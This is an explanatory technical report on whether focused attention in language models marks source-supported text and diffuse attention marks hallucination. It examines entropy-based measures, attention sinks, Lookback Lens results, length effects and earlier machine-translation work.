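# Does focused attention mark supported text and diffuse attention mark hallucination?

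## The claim and the terms it uses

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, sometimes produce fluent text that is false or that their source does not support. Researchers call this hallucination. Several methods for detecting it use the model's attention weights, which are numbers that set how much each earlier word contributes when the model computes the next one. Many of these methods start from the intuition that attention is focused on the evidence when the model produces supported words and spread out when it hallucinates.

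In *Detecting Contextual Hallucinations in Large Language Models with Frequency-Aware Attention*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2026) compare attention for a supported word and an unsupported one. They asked LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a small open model from Meta, a question about a short text and told it to answer strictly from that text. The answer included "rainy", which the text supports, and "December", which does not appear in it. When they plotted the attention weights, the curve for "December" had sharper peaks and more abrupt changes from one position to the next than the curve for "rainy". That is not obviously what "spread out" means, although a curve with many separate spikes can be both jagged and spread out. One pair of words is too little evidence to test the intuition, but it shows that "focused" needs an exact meaning before anyone can.

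### Attention weights

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It writes one token at a time and adds each new token to the input for the next. *Attention Is All You Need* (Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues, 2017) introduced the transformer, the design that nearly all current models use. A transformer represents each token as a list of numbers, and each layer in turn revises these lists. Every layer contains several attention heads, which carry information from earlier positions to the current one.

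A head first computes a query from the current token, and a key and a value from every position up to and including the current one. It then compares the query with each key, which yields a score for each position. A function called softmax turns the scores *s* into weights:

$$\alpha_j = \frac{e^{s_j}}{e^{s_1} + e^{s_2} + \dots + e^{s_n}}$$

The head's output is the sum of all the values, each multiplied by its weight. Three positions with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Three equal scores give weights of a third each. Each attention weight is between 0 and 1, and one head's weights for one token always sum to 1. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat has 32 layers with 32 heads each, so the model computes 1,024 separate sets of weights for every token. The weights that help to choose a word come from the position just before it, because the word does not exist yet when the model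 computes them.

An attention sink is a position, often the first token, that receives much attention regardless of its meaning. Xiao, Tian and colleagues named the phenomenon in *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (2023). They traced it to softmax, which makes the attention weights sum to 1, so a head must assign all its weight even when no position matches strongly.

### Unsupported text and false text

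The word "hallucination" is used for both unsupported text, which the source neither states nor implies, and factually wrong text. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a document that says the 2024 Summer Olympics took place on Mars. When asked where the games took place according to the document, a model answers "Paris", which is true but unsupported. The supported answer would have been "Mars", which is false.

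Bang and colleagues want to reserve "hallucination" for output that is inconsistent with the input or the training data, and to treat factual error as a separate problem. By their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, although the answer is out of date. Other researchers merge the two faults. *Hallucination Detection and Mitigation in Large Language Models* (Pesaranghader and Li, 2026), a guide for practitioners, defines hallucination as content that is factually incorrect or unsupported. This report uses the broad definition and notes which fault each study tests. The distinction matters for attention because a model that answers from memory, with no source in front of it, has no evidence in the text to focus on.

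Six datasets recur in the experiments:

- RAGTruth, by Niu, Wu and colleagues (2024), contains nearly 18,000 responses that six models wrote from supplied material, with human labels on the exact words that the material does not support.
- HaluEval-QA is the question-answering part of *HaluEval*, by Li, Cheng and colleagues (2023): 10,000 questions, each with a supplied passage, a right answer and a wrong answer that ChatGPT wrote on request.
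- TruthfulQA, by Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021), has 817 questions that invite common misconceptions. It supplies no passage, and the standard is literal truth about the world.
- TriviaQA, by Joshi, Choi and colleagues (2017), pairs about 95,000 trivia questions and answers with documents that the researchers gathered separately.
- HotpotQA, by Yang, Qi and colleagues (2018), has about 113,000 questions, most of which need facts from more than one Wikipedia paragraph. Crowd workers marked the sentences that support each answer.
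- FEVER, by Thorne, Vlachos and colleagues (2018), has 185,445 claims that annotators checked against Wikipedia and marked as supported, refuted or lacking enough information.

RAGTruth tests support in the strict sense. Niu and colleagues count an unsupported detail as hallucinated even when it may well be true, such as a claim that a restaurant takes credit cards when the supplied data never mentions payment. They tag these cases so that users can exclude them. Two annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but on only 78.8% of the marked spans, so part of any detector's word-level error will come from noise in the labels. TruthfulQA tests only truth, although people often mistake it for a hallucination benchmark, as Bang and colleagues complain.

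What the other datasets test depends more on how an experimenter uses them. TriviaQA can test support if the model is given the accompanying documents, but otherwise it tests what the model remembers. The wrong answers in HaluEval-QA are typically both unsupported and false. For example, one in the instructions to ChatGPT has "U.S. Highway 70" where the passage has "U.S. Highway 60". A model that processes this answer did not choose it, so its attention may differ from its attention when it makes a mistake of its own.

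### The claim and its four premises

Qi and colleagues describe the intuition that "grounded generation exhibits focused and consistent evidence attribution", while hallucination goes with "diffuse or ambiguous attention". They report this as the motive behind earlier detectors. Their own hypothesis concerns how abruptly attention changes between neighbouring positions, so it does not rest on this intuition.

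Other papers come closer to making the claim themselves. *Detecting Hallucination in LLMs* (2026) reports more diffuse attention in hallucinated responses from two text models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B. *When Looking Is Not Enough* (2026) makes the argument for models that answer questions about images, where many of the positions are image patches. In its account, a faithful model should concentrate attention on the region that contains the answer, and a model that fails to find that region scatters attention over irrelevant patches. Pesaranghader and Li include a looser version in practical guidance, mentioning divergent attention maps as a possible sign of unstable reasoning.

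The summary by Qi and colleagues combines several notions. "Focused" concerns spread, or how evenly attention is divided over positions. Attention entropy is the usual measure of spread, and concentration is its opposite. "Consistent" concerns steadiness, or how little attention varies between neighbouring positions, successive tokens or heads. "Evidence" concerns both location, because the weight has to fall on the relevant part of the source, and the amount of attention on the source, which is the total weight on source positions however it is divided. "Attribution" goes further, because it means identifying the parts of the source that the output depended on, which is a question of cause and effect.

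The core claim is that when a model writes from a source, its attention is more concentrated for supported tokens than for unsupported ones, and that the difference is large enough to tell the two apart. The usual argument for this depends on four premises.

1. Attention weights show which evidence the model used.
2. A supported token depends on few positions.
3. Without matching evidence, attention spreads out.
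4. The difference shows in a summary number across heads, models and tasks.

The case for reading attention weights as evidence rests on the fact that a head's output is a weighted sum. Each term in that sum is a weight times a value, so a position with a large weight can still contribute little. A position with a weight of 0.9 and a value of size 0.01 adds 0.009, while a position with a weight of 0.1 and a value of size 1 adds 0.1, about eleven times as much. This happens in practice. *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (2024) describes sinks as storing surplus attention that may contribute nothing to the value computation. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 200 studies, defines a sink by the mismatch between its large share of attention and its small contribution. If weights don't measure contribution, concentrated attention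 might still predict support, but for a different reason.

The number of positions a supported token depends on varies with the task. A name copied from a passage may depend on only one. One HotpotQA question asks for the former band of the Mother Love Bone member who died just before the release of the album "Apple". The answer, Malfunkshun, depends on five sentences in two paragraphs. Thorne and colleagues found that about 17% of FEVER claims need several sentences combined, and Joshi and colleagues found the same for 40% of a sample of TriviaQA questions with Wikipedia documents. Evidence can also be redundant. For the claim "Akshay Kumar is an actor", an expert annotator on FEVER added 34 sentences as evidence, most of them film listings.

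A defender of the claim can reply that the model combines these facts in its earlier layers, so a later head needs to attend only to the position of the name "Malfunkshun". That is possible, and the later head's attention would then be focused, as the claim predicts. But its weights would not show most of the evidence the answer depends on.

The premise that attention spreads out when nothing matches is mathematically the most doubtful of the four. Softmax weights depend only on the differences between scores, so scores of −5, −9 and −9 put 96% of the weight on the first position even though all three are low. When nothing matches well, attention spreads evenly only if all the positions match about equally badly.

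Attention sinks are a further reason for doubt, because they concentrate surplus attention on a single token. According to Su and colleagues, the first token often receives the largest weight in 98% of the heads of LLaMA and other widely used models. Xiao and colleagues tested whether the meaning of the first tokens matters. When Llama-2-13B could attend only to the most recent 1,024 tokens of a long book, its perplexity, a measure of prediction error, was 5,158. When it could also attend to the first four tokens, its perplexity was 5.40, and replacing those four with line breaks gave 5.60. The model needed tokens in those positions, but their meaning hardly mattered. The sum-to-one rule appears to be at least part of the cause, since *When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* reports no sinks in models of up to a billion parameters that used a form of attention without it.

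A passage may also contain plenty of text that matches an unsupported statement. According to the passage in a RAGTruth example, 3D ultrasounds are best between 20 and 32 weeks of pregnancy, and the best pictures come between 24 and 30 weeks. The model recommended 20 to 32 weeks "for the best pictures". An attention head could focus sharply on the numbers 20 and 32 in the passage while the model used them in the wrong statement.

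Even if the first three premises hold, a detector still has to reduce a thousand or so sets of attention weights to something it can compare. Attention heads have different functions, and averaging over all of them can hide a difference present in only a few. Results also vary between models. *From Attribution to Abstention* (2026), on summaries of clinical text, reports that concentrated attention was a reliable sign of factual grounding in HuatuoGPT, a model with medical training. In the general-purpose Qwen3-8B, only the peak attention value did meaningfully better than chance. The paper suggests that Qwen3-8B's attention may be diffuse even for well-supported content, which would be a direct exception to the claim.

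### AUROC

Most of the experiments report their results as AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that a score ranks a random hallucinated case above a random sound one. Suppose a detector uses the spread of attention as its score, and two hallucinated words score 0.9 and 0.4 while three sound words score 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. Of the six possible pairs of a hallucinated word and a sound one, the hallucinated word scores higher in all but one, 0.4 against 0.5. The AUROC is therefore 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.0.

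AUROC needs no cut-off between "hallucinated" and "sound", and the rarity of hallucination does not distort it. This is useful because only about 5% of tokens were hallucinated in the RAGTruth summaries that Qi and colleagues used, so a detector that flagged nothing would be right about 95% of the time. A detector with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. In 1,000 tokens from such summaries, about 53 would be hallucinated. A detector that caught 80% of those and wrongly flagged 20% of the sound tokens would flag about 231 tokens, only 42 of them correctly.

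An AUROC below 0.5 means the score tends to rank cases in the wrong order. In a direction-fixed test, where the researchers say beforehand that more spread means hallucination, a result of 0.3 would count against the claim. A trained probe, a small classifier fitted to labelled examples, can learn for each head whether more or less spread goes with hallucination, so it could turn the same pattern into a score of 0.7. A high AUROC from a probe shows that attention carries information about hallucination, but not whether hallucinated text had the more diffuse attention.

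## Measuring the amount and the spread of attention

Testing the claim requires two numbers, one for how much attention the source receives and one for how evenly a head divides its attention. Researchers use several formulas for each. Different formulas can give conflicting results, and even a single formula can give opposite results depending on which positions, heads and tokens are included.

### The amount of attention on the source

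The amount is a simple sum, so source weights of 0.50, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05 give an amount of 0.90.

The best-known detector based on amount compares averages instead of sums. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, start from the hypothesis that hallucination depends on how far a model attends to the supplied context rather than to its own earlier output. For each head they take the mean weight per context token and the mean weight per newly generated token, and combine them into a lookback ratio:

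$$\text{lookback ratio} = \frac{\text{mean weight on context}}{\text{mean weight on context} + \text{mean weight on new tokens}}$$

A head that attends equally to every position has a ratio of exactly 0.5, however long the context and the response are. Because the ratio uses mean attention per token, it can differ greatly from the share of attention on the context. Suppose the context has 1,000 tokens, and a head puts 0.9 of its weight there and 0.1 on the response. If the response is 10 tokens long, the means are 0.0009 and 0.01, and the ratio is 0.08. If the response is 100 tokens long and the head splits its weight the same way, the means are 0.0009 and 0.001, and the ratio is 0.47.

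Later papers do not all define the lookback ratio the same way. The original puts attention to the context in the numerator, so a low ratio is the warning sign. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) puts attention to the response in the numerator, and so associates a high ratio with hallucination. The two versions add up to 1, so the swap makes no difference to a trained probe, but it would reverse the result of a test that fixes in advance whether a high or a low ratio signals hallucination. *What are Models Thinking about?* (2025) uses "lookback ratio" to mean the share of a token's attention that goes to earlier tokens of any kind, which does not separate the source from the response.

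"Context" also includes more than the evidence. *AggTruth* (2025) points out that Lookback Lens counts the entire prompt, including the user's question and the system prompt, which holds the developer's standing instructions. Lookback Lens also counts the first token, which is usually the attention sink. In Llama 3.2-3B, Binkowski and colleagues found that the token with the highest average attention from later tokens was almost always in the prompt. They argue that such a sink is not a reliable sign of grounding. A head could therefore have a high lookback ratio while giving almost no attention to the relevant passage.

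### What Lookback Lens found

Chuang and colleagues tested whether a model's responses were supported by the text it was given, not whether they were true. LLaMA-2-7B-Chat summarised 1,000 news articles and answered 2,655 questions. For each question, it received one document that contained the answer and two irrelevant ones. GPT-4o, a larger model from OpenAI, then marked the parts of each response that did not follow from the article or documents. It found unsupported content in about half of the summaries and a third of the answers. Human judges checked 70 summaries and agreed with GPT-4o on 68.

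The researchers averaged each head's lookback ratio over a span of text and trained a probe on the resulting 1,024 numbers per span. For comparison, they trained other probes on the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer revises. The results below are AUROCs for the lookback probe and a probe on the hidden states of layer 28.

| Training and test | Lookback ratios | Hidden states |
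|---|---|---|
| Question answering, same task | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Summaries, same task | 0.89 | 0.83 |
| Trained on questions, tested on summaries | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Trained on summaries, tested on questions | 0.82 | 0.85 |

In these tests, each span given to the probes was either wholly hallucinated or wholly free of hallucination, but a detector in use does not receive text already divided this way. When Chuang and colleagues used sliding windows of eight tokens instead, the lookback probe's AUROC on the task it was not trained on fell to 0.66 in both directions of transfer. The hidden-state probe's AUROC fell further, to 0.58 and 0.59.

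For some heads, a high lookback ratio predicted supported text, and for others a low ratio did, so these figures do not show that more attention to the source means better support. When the probe was transferred from questions to summaries, its AUROC was 0.75 using only the 100 heads with the most positive coefficients, 0.74 using the 100 most negative, and 0.83 using the 100 largest in magnitude. Chuang and colleagues conjecture that the positive heads tie the response to the context, while the negative heads keep it consistent with itself.

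If that is right, averaging the ratio over all heads would cancel much of the signal. Ostmeier, Axelrod and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Stable Attention Heads Signal LLM Correctness*, tried the average without training and got a mean AUROC of only 0.586 across five models and five datasets. But they were predicting whether answers were correct, and in their TriviaQA test the model had no passage to attend to.

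The useful heads also differ between models. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared lookback ratios for the same hallucinated token in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, which have the same number of layers and heads. The correlation between heads in matching positions was 0.04. Chuang and colleagues had to fit a regression that mapped the 1,600 heads of LLaMA-2-13B-Chat to the smaller model's 1,024 before they could apply their probe to it. When trained on questions and tested on summaries, the transferred probe had an AUROC of 0.74, compared with 0.84 for a probe trained on the larger model itself.

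Ogasa and Arase (2025), in *Hallucination Detection using Multi-View Attention Features*, had much worse results with Lookback Lens on RAGTruth. It correctly flagged no hallucinated tokens in the summaries. They found that the probe had learned to predict "no hallucination" for nearly every token because hallucinated tokens are so rare. This result comes from a single cut-off, and the probe may have ranked the tokens better than it suggests. Ogasa and Arase also took the attention weights from Llama-3-8B-Instruct as it processed text that other models had written. Chuang and colleagues had avoided this set-up because they considered a model's attention more meaningful when the model wrote the text itself.

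The lookback score can also improve a model's output. Chuang and colleagues had LLaMA-2-7B-Chat sample eight continuations at a time and keep the one that the probe scored as least likely to be hallucinated. On a second set of news articles, the share of fully supported summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%.

All of this evidence concerns whether attention falls on the prompt or on the response, not how widely it spreads. A head that puts 0.6 of its weight on one context token has the same lookback ratio as a head that divides 0.6 evenly among a thousand such tokens. Lookback Lens could therefore work well even if attention were equally diffuse for supported and unsupported text.

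### Formulas for spread

Attention entropy is normally the Shannon entropy of the weights:

$$H = -\sum_{j=1}^{n} \alpha_j \log \alpha_j$$

Entropy is measured in nats when the logarithms are natural. It is 0 when one position has all the weight, and it reaches its maximum, log *n*, when all *n* positions have equal weight. Raising *e* to the power *H* gives an effective number of positions. For example, an entropy of 1.39 nats corresponds to weight divided evenly among four positions.

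The maximum entropy grows with the number of positions, so Ogasa and Arase divide the entropy by it. The result, *H* / log *n*, runs from 0 to 1. Normalising can change which of two tokens looks more focused. Suppose an early token has an entropy of 3.0 over 100 positions, and a later one has 3.5 over 2,000. The later token's attention is more spread out by raw entropy, but more focused after normalisation (0.46, compared with 0.65 for the early token). Ogasa and Arase normalise what they call incoming entropy in the same way. It measures how evenly a token receives attention from later tokens. The claim is about the attention a token gives, so outgoing entropy is the relevant measure.

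van Dijk (2026), in *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals*, subtracts instead of dividing. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, takes a simple form when the second distribution is uniform:

$$D = \log T - H$$

Here *T* is the number of positions, and a high divergence means concentrated attention. For a fixed *T*, the divergence falls by as much as entropy rises, but it also grows with *T*. A head with an entropy of 1 nat has a divergence of 3.6 over 100 positions and 5.9 over 1,000, because staying focused on the same few positions is a larger departure from uniform attention when there are more positions.

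Ostmeier and colleagues use squared weights. The 2-Rényi entropy is

$$H_2 = -\log \sum_j \alpha_j^2$$

and they convert it to 1 − exp(−*H*₂), which is simply 1 minus the sum of the squared weights. That sum is the chance that two independent draws from the attention distribution land on the same position, so the converted measure is the chance that they land on different ones. It also measures how easily the pattern could change. When the score of position *j* rises slightly, its weight changes at the rate α*ⱼ*(1 − α*ⱼ*), and adding these rates over all positions gives the same quantity. In mathematical terms it is the trace of the softmax Jacobian, the table of all such rates.

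Shannon entropy and the squared measure can rank heads differently, because squaring makes small weights nearly irrelevant, while Shannon entropy gives the long tail more importance. For example, one head might put half its weight on a single token and scatter the rest evenly over 500 others, while a second divides its weight evenly among ten tokens. The first is more spread out by Shannon entropy, at 3.80 nats against 2.30. But 1 minus the sum of squares is 0.75 for the first and 0.90 for the second, which makes the second more spread out. The idea of "focused attention" is too vague to determine which measure a detector should use.

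The variance of the weights is the sum of squares in another form:

$$\text{variance} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_j \alpha_j^2 - \frac{1}{n^2}$$

High variance therefore means low spread. For a given number of positions, variance ranks heads in the same order of concentration as the squared measure. But variance shrinks as the text grows longer, so even a head with all its weight on one token has a variance of only 0.0099 over 100 positions and 0.000999 over 1,000.

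None of these measures depends on the order of the positions. Three large weights give the same value whether they fall on neighbouring words or are scattered through the passage, so the jaggedness that Qi and colleagues describe requires separate measures.

Researchers also disagree about what the measures should predict. Ostmeier and colleagues predict in advance that a wrong answer is more likely when attention is more spread out. *What are Models Thinking about?* treats low entropy as a possible warning, because the model's attention may be stuck on a few tokens. Ogasa and Arase likewise assume that attention is biased when a model hallucinates and balanced when it doesn't.

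### Which positions to include

The choice of positions can matter more than the formula. In the constructed example below, a head can attend to five positions: the first input token and four source tokens.

| | First token | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 | Source 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row B | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Row D | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

Row B resembles a head with an attention sink, with most of its weight on the first token and the rest spread evenly over the source. Row D has most of its weight on two source tokens. The spread can be computed over the whole row or over the source alone. For the source alone, the four source weights are first renormalised by dividing them by their total, so that they sum to 1. Row B then becomes 0.25 on each source token, and row D becomes 0.56, 0.33, 0.06 and 0.06.

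| Measure | B, whole row | D, whole row | B, source only | D, source only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shannon entropy (nats) | 0.78 | 1.24 | 1.39 | 1.01 |
| Normalised entropy | 0.48 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.73 |
| Divergence from uniform (nats) | 0.83 | 0.37 | 0.00 | 0.37 |
| 2-Rényi entropy (nats) | 0.43 | 1.04 | 1.39 | 0.85 |
| 1 minus the sum of squares | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.57 |
| Variance | 0.090 | 0.031 | 0.000 | 0.044 |

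By every measure, B is more focused than D over the whole row but less focused over the source alone, where its attention is spread evenly across the four positions. A detector that treated low whole-row entropy as a sign of support would rate B as better supported, although B gives the source only 0.20 of its attention and D gives it 0.90.

The reversal happens because whole-row entropy mixes amount with spread. If *A* is the amount of attention on the source, the entropy of the row splits exactly into three parts:

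$$H = h(A) + A \, H_{\text{source}} + (1 - A)\, H_{\text{rest}}$$

*h*(*A*) is the entropy of the two-way split between the source and everything else. *H*₍source₎ and *H*₍rest₎ are the entropies within each part after renormalising. In this example the rest is a single token, so its entropy is 0. For row B the sum is 0.50 + 0.20 × 1.39 = 0.78, and for row D it is 0.33 + 0.90 × 1.01 = 1.24. B divides its attention evenly over the source, but this adds only 0.28 to the total because the source gets just 0.20 of the attention. Whole-row entropy can therefore rise when a head moves its weight from a sink to the evidence, a shift that a defender of the claim would expect for supported text.

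Measuring the spread over source tokens alone avoids this problem but discards the amount of attention the source receives. A head that gave one source token 0.0009 and the other source tokens 0.0001 in total would look sharply focused after renormalising, although 99.9% of its attention went elsewhere. A fair test of the claim has to report both the amount and the spread.

### Heads, layers and tokens

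Researchers can reduce many heads to one number by averaging their entropies, or by averaging their attention weights and taking the entropy of the result. If two heads each put all their weight on a different token, their average entropy is 0, but their averaged weights are 0.5 and 0.5, which have an entropy of 0.69 nats. Averaging the weights first never gives the lower value, because it adds the disagreement between heads to the spread within them. In a model with 1,024 heads, each focused entirely on a different token, it would give 6.93 nats. Ostmeier et al. and van Dijk both compute spread for each head before combining heads, so their measures of spread don't include disagreement between heads.

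Averaging over layers also hides differences between them. *Layer-Specific Scaling of Positional Encodings for Superior Long-Context Modeling* (2025) reports lower attention entropy in the middle layers than in the first and last ones. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) measured entropy in three layers of each model and found that the most informative layer depended on the data. It was the first layer on HaluEval-QA, but the middle layer for Mistral-7B on a synthetic benchmark.

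The measurement also depends on which tokens are used. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* uses only the last token, Chuang and colleagues average over a span, and Ostmeier and colleagues average over a whole section, such as the question or the answer. Averaging can dilute a local signal. For example, if a 40-token answer contains a wrong two-token name, and those two tokens have an entropy of 3.0 while the others have 2.0, the average is 2.05.

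In van Dijk's experiment on TriviaQA, Llama-3.2-3B answered questions without a supplied passage, and a trained probe predicted whether the answers matched the reference, so the experiment tested truth. The AUROC was 0.871 with only the answer tokens, 0.822 with the question and answer together, and 0.767 with only the question. In the question-only case, the model had not yet written anything, so the probe could not have been detecting attention to evidence for a particular word. It may have learned which questions are hard. In a separate comparison, taking the highest value in the answer instead of the mean lowered the AUROC from 0.858 to 0.795.

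### Why entropy grows with length

Raw entropy tends to be higher in longer texts, even when the level of support is the same. One reason is that its maximum, log *n* for *n* positions, rises with length. Another is that softmax gives some weight to every position, so each added token takes a little weight from the others. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) proved in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that if the scores stay within a fixed range, every weight must eventually shrink towards zero as the text grows.

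The proof is short. Let δ be the gap between the highest and lowest possible scores. A weight is one exponential divided by the sum of *n* of them. It is largest when its own score is as high as possible and the others are as low as possible, and smallest in the opposite case. So every weight satisfies

$$\frac{e^{-\delta}}{n} \le \alpha_j \le \frac{e^{\delta}}{n}$$

Since no weight exceeds *e*^δ / *n*, the entropy must lie between log *n* − δ and log *n*, so it grows with log *n*. Veličković and colleagues also proved that the scores of an ordinary transformer stay within a fixed range, because its vocabulary is finite.

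They measured δ by running two of Google's Gemma models on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. The average across heads was 5.69 in Gemma 2B and 5.82 in Gemma 7B. Suppose that one position is relevant to a head and scores 5.69 higher than the others, which all have equal scores. The table shows how attention changes as the number of positions grows.

| Positions | Weight on the match | Entropy | Normalised entropy | Divergence from uniform |
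|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.32 | 0.12 | 2.45 |
| 100 | 0.75 | 1.72 | 0.37 | 2.89 |
| 1,000 | 0.23 | 5.87 | 0.85 | 1.04 |
| 4,000 | 0.07 | 7.97 | 0.96 | 0.32 |

The match is equally good in every row, but the head looks sharply focused over 16 positions and almost completely diffuse over 4,000. Dividing the entropy by log *n* does not remove this effect. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (Vasylenko, Pitorro and colleagues, 2025) proves that *H* / log *n* approaches 1 as *n* grows, for any softmax head with bounded scores. This follows from the limits above, because a fixed δ becomes negligible beside log *n*. *Retrieval Mechanisms Surpass Long-Context Scaling in Time Series Forecasting* (2026) reports the same trend in a forecasting model, where normalised entropy rose from 0.952 with 336 past measurements to 0.989 with 3,000.

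The theorem describes what happens once a text is long enough, so a long text does not necessarily make every head look diffuse. The largest δ in Gemma 2B was 14.78. A head with that range could in principle keep nearly all its weight on one token among thousands, and the upper limit on its weights does not fall below 1 until the text has about 2.6 million tokens. Adding a token can also lower entropy if that token matches so well that it draws most of the weight.

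Diffuse attention can still do harm. Veličković and colleagues trained a small model with one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy fell from 98.6% on sets of 16 to 53.8% on sets of 1,024 and 12.4% on sets of 16,384, as the attention spread out. Sharpening the attention without retraining the model raised accuracy on sets of 1,024 only to 57.7%. Spread and error can therefore rise together because the input is longer. A detector that relied on raw entropy might flag long inputs without distinguishing supported from unsupported words within them.

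Some researchers counteract the effect inside the model by multiplying the attention scores by a factor that grows with length. In *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* (2026), scaling the queries with the logarithm of the length raised one model's accuracy on a retrieval task with several keys from 4% to 97% at 32,000 tokens. *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention* (Hayase and Karakida, 2026) shows that the right factor depends on how many positions score close to the best one. If the factor is too small, the leading positions stay tied, and if it is too large, the entropy collapses. Vasylenko and colleagues let each head of a small language model learn its own factor, and the learned factors differed markedly. A single formula is therefore unlikely to correct entropy for length in every head.

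Holding length constant is safer. *Explaining Length Extrapolation Across Attention Architectures* measures the effect of length alone by comparing attention from the same final 16 tokens while adding only earlier text. A hallucination study can instead keep length nearly constant by comparing supported and unsupported tokens within one response. In the RAGTruth summaries, the average source has 723 tokens and the average summary 136, by Ogasa and Arase's count. For a head with perfectly even attention, entropy would rise by only about 0.17 nats from the start of such a summary to its end, but by 2.2 nats from the shortest source (225 tokens) to the longest (2,063 tokens).

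## Why supported text might go with concentrated attention

The intuition that focused attention marks supported text comes from neural machine translation, where researchers used attention weights as a guide to which source word each translated word came from. A typical translation system has an encoder, which turns the source sentence into a list of numbers for each token, and a decoder, which writes the translation one token at a time and attends to the source through cross-attention. For each output token, the cross-attention weights cover only the source tokens and sum to 1.

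### Attention as word alignment

In a nearly word-for-word translation, each output word tends to have one strong connection to the source word it translates. Rikters and Fishel (2017), in *Confidence through Attention*, turned this pattern into a confidence score. They reasoned that a good translation has strong connections between one or two tokens on each side, while scattered connections suggest a poor one. Their score penalises source tokens whose total attention from the output is far above or below 1. It also includes an "absentmindedness penalty" for spread:

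$$\text{penalty} = \frac{1}{I} \sum_i \sum_j \alpha_{ij} \log \alpha_{ij}$$

Here α*ᵢⱼ* is the attention from output token *i* to source token *j*, and *I* is the length of the source sentence. The inner sum is the negative of the attention entropy, so more spread-out attention gives a lower score. (The paper's formula has an extra minus sign, which would reward spread, but its worked examples have negative values.) A matching penalty applies to source tokens that contribute to too many output tokens.

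In one bad translation, a report of 71 traffic accidents in Latvia became a sentence about the EU's "European Year of Intercultural Dialogue". That translation had an absentmindedness penalty of −2.81, compared with −1.08 for a good translation, "he was a good man with a broad heart".

Human judgments gave much weaker support. Native Latvian speakers compared two systems' translations of 200 sentences in each direction between English and Latvian. When the judges had a preference, the penalty favoured the same translation in about 56% of pairs for translations into Latvian, but in only 40% for translations into English, where the preferred translation more often had the more scattered attention. The judges were rating overall quality, which covers many faults besides hallucination.

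Rikters and Fishel suggest that the score penalises non-literal translations too heavily. Judges thought highly of one translated sentence, but some of its function words had no clear counterpart in the source, and it scored poorly. This is a problem for the premise that a supported token depends on few positions, because a translator who rephrases a clause may need the whole clause to choose each word.

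The score had mixed success in practice too. Rikters and Fishel used it to select the better half of a large set of machine-translated sentences, then added that half to the training data of new systems. They measured the results with BLEU, which rates how closely a translation matches a reference on a scale of 0 to 100. Compared with adding the whole set, adding only the selected half raised BLEU from 13.81 to 14.83 for Latvian to English but lowered it from 13.50 to 12.76 for English to Latvian.

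Highly focused attention can also accompany a failed translation. *Debugging Neural Machine Translations* (Rikters, 2018) describes a system that copied the English sentence "Kepler measures spin rates of stars in Pleiades cluster" instead of translating it into Latvian. Attention linked identical words one to one, so the original score gave the copy 95% confidence. Adding a penalty for overlap with the source reduced this to 25%. The source supports every word of the copy, so it is not a hallucination, but the original score rewarded copying rather than translation.

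Rikters and Fishel studied recurrent networks, which preceded the transformer and had a single set of attention weights for each output word. It was fairly natural to read those weights as word alignment. That reading is harder in deeper models, where each layer attends to only part of the sentence, as Rikters notes. In one system with 15 decoder layers, the summed attention appeared to connect every source token to every output token.

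### Attention in hallucinated translations

*Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation* (Agarwal, Wong-Fannjiang and colleagues, 2018) uses "hallucination" for translations unrelated to their source. The researchers induced them by inserting an extra token into the source sentence. According to *Hallucination*, an online summary of this research, the method worked on 73% of sentences when the system always chose the most probable next token, and on 48% when it kept several candidate translations open. The researchers also found "signatures in the attention matrix" of networks that hallucinate. This shows that the attention was unusual, but not necessarily that it was diffuse.

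*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (2022) used a similar method, but inserted an unknown token into the output so far rather than into the source. It counted a case as a hallucination when the BLEU score was at least 20 without the extra token and at most 3 with it. It measured how much each input token contributes to the output and found that the source contributed little when the model hallucinated. Cross-attention weights can't show this directly because they sum to 1 over the source even when the source has almost no effect on the translation, so only their distribution can change.

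Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues (2022), in *Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation*, tested that distribution. Optimal transport is a branch of mathematics that measures the distance between two distributions by the least work needed to turn one into the other. For each translation, they averaged the cross-attention weights over all heads in the last decoder layer and over all output tokens. This gave one average weight π*ⱼ* for each of the *n* source tokens. Their first detector measures the distance between these averages and an even distribution:

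$$D = \frac{1}{2} \sum_j \left| \pi_j - \frac{1}{n} \right|$$

They treated a large distance, meaning concentrated attention, as the sign of hallucination, the reverse of the intuition about diffuse attention. They did so because earlier researchers had seen hallucinated translations in which most of the attention went to a few irrelevant tokens, such as punctuation and the end-of-sentence marker.

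The second detector compares a translation's averaged attention with that of good translations of similar length. The score is the average distance to the four closest ones, so it doesn't depend on assuming that attention in hallucinations is concentrated or diffuse. A combined detector uses this score unless the first detector's score is extremely high.

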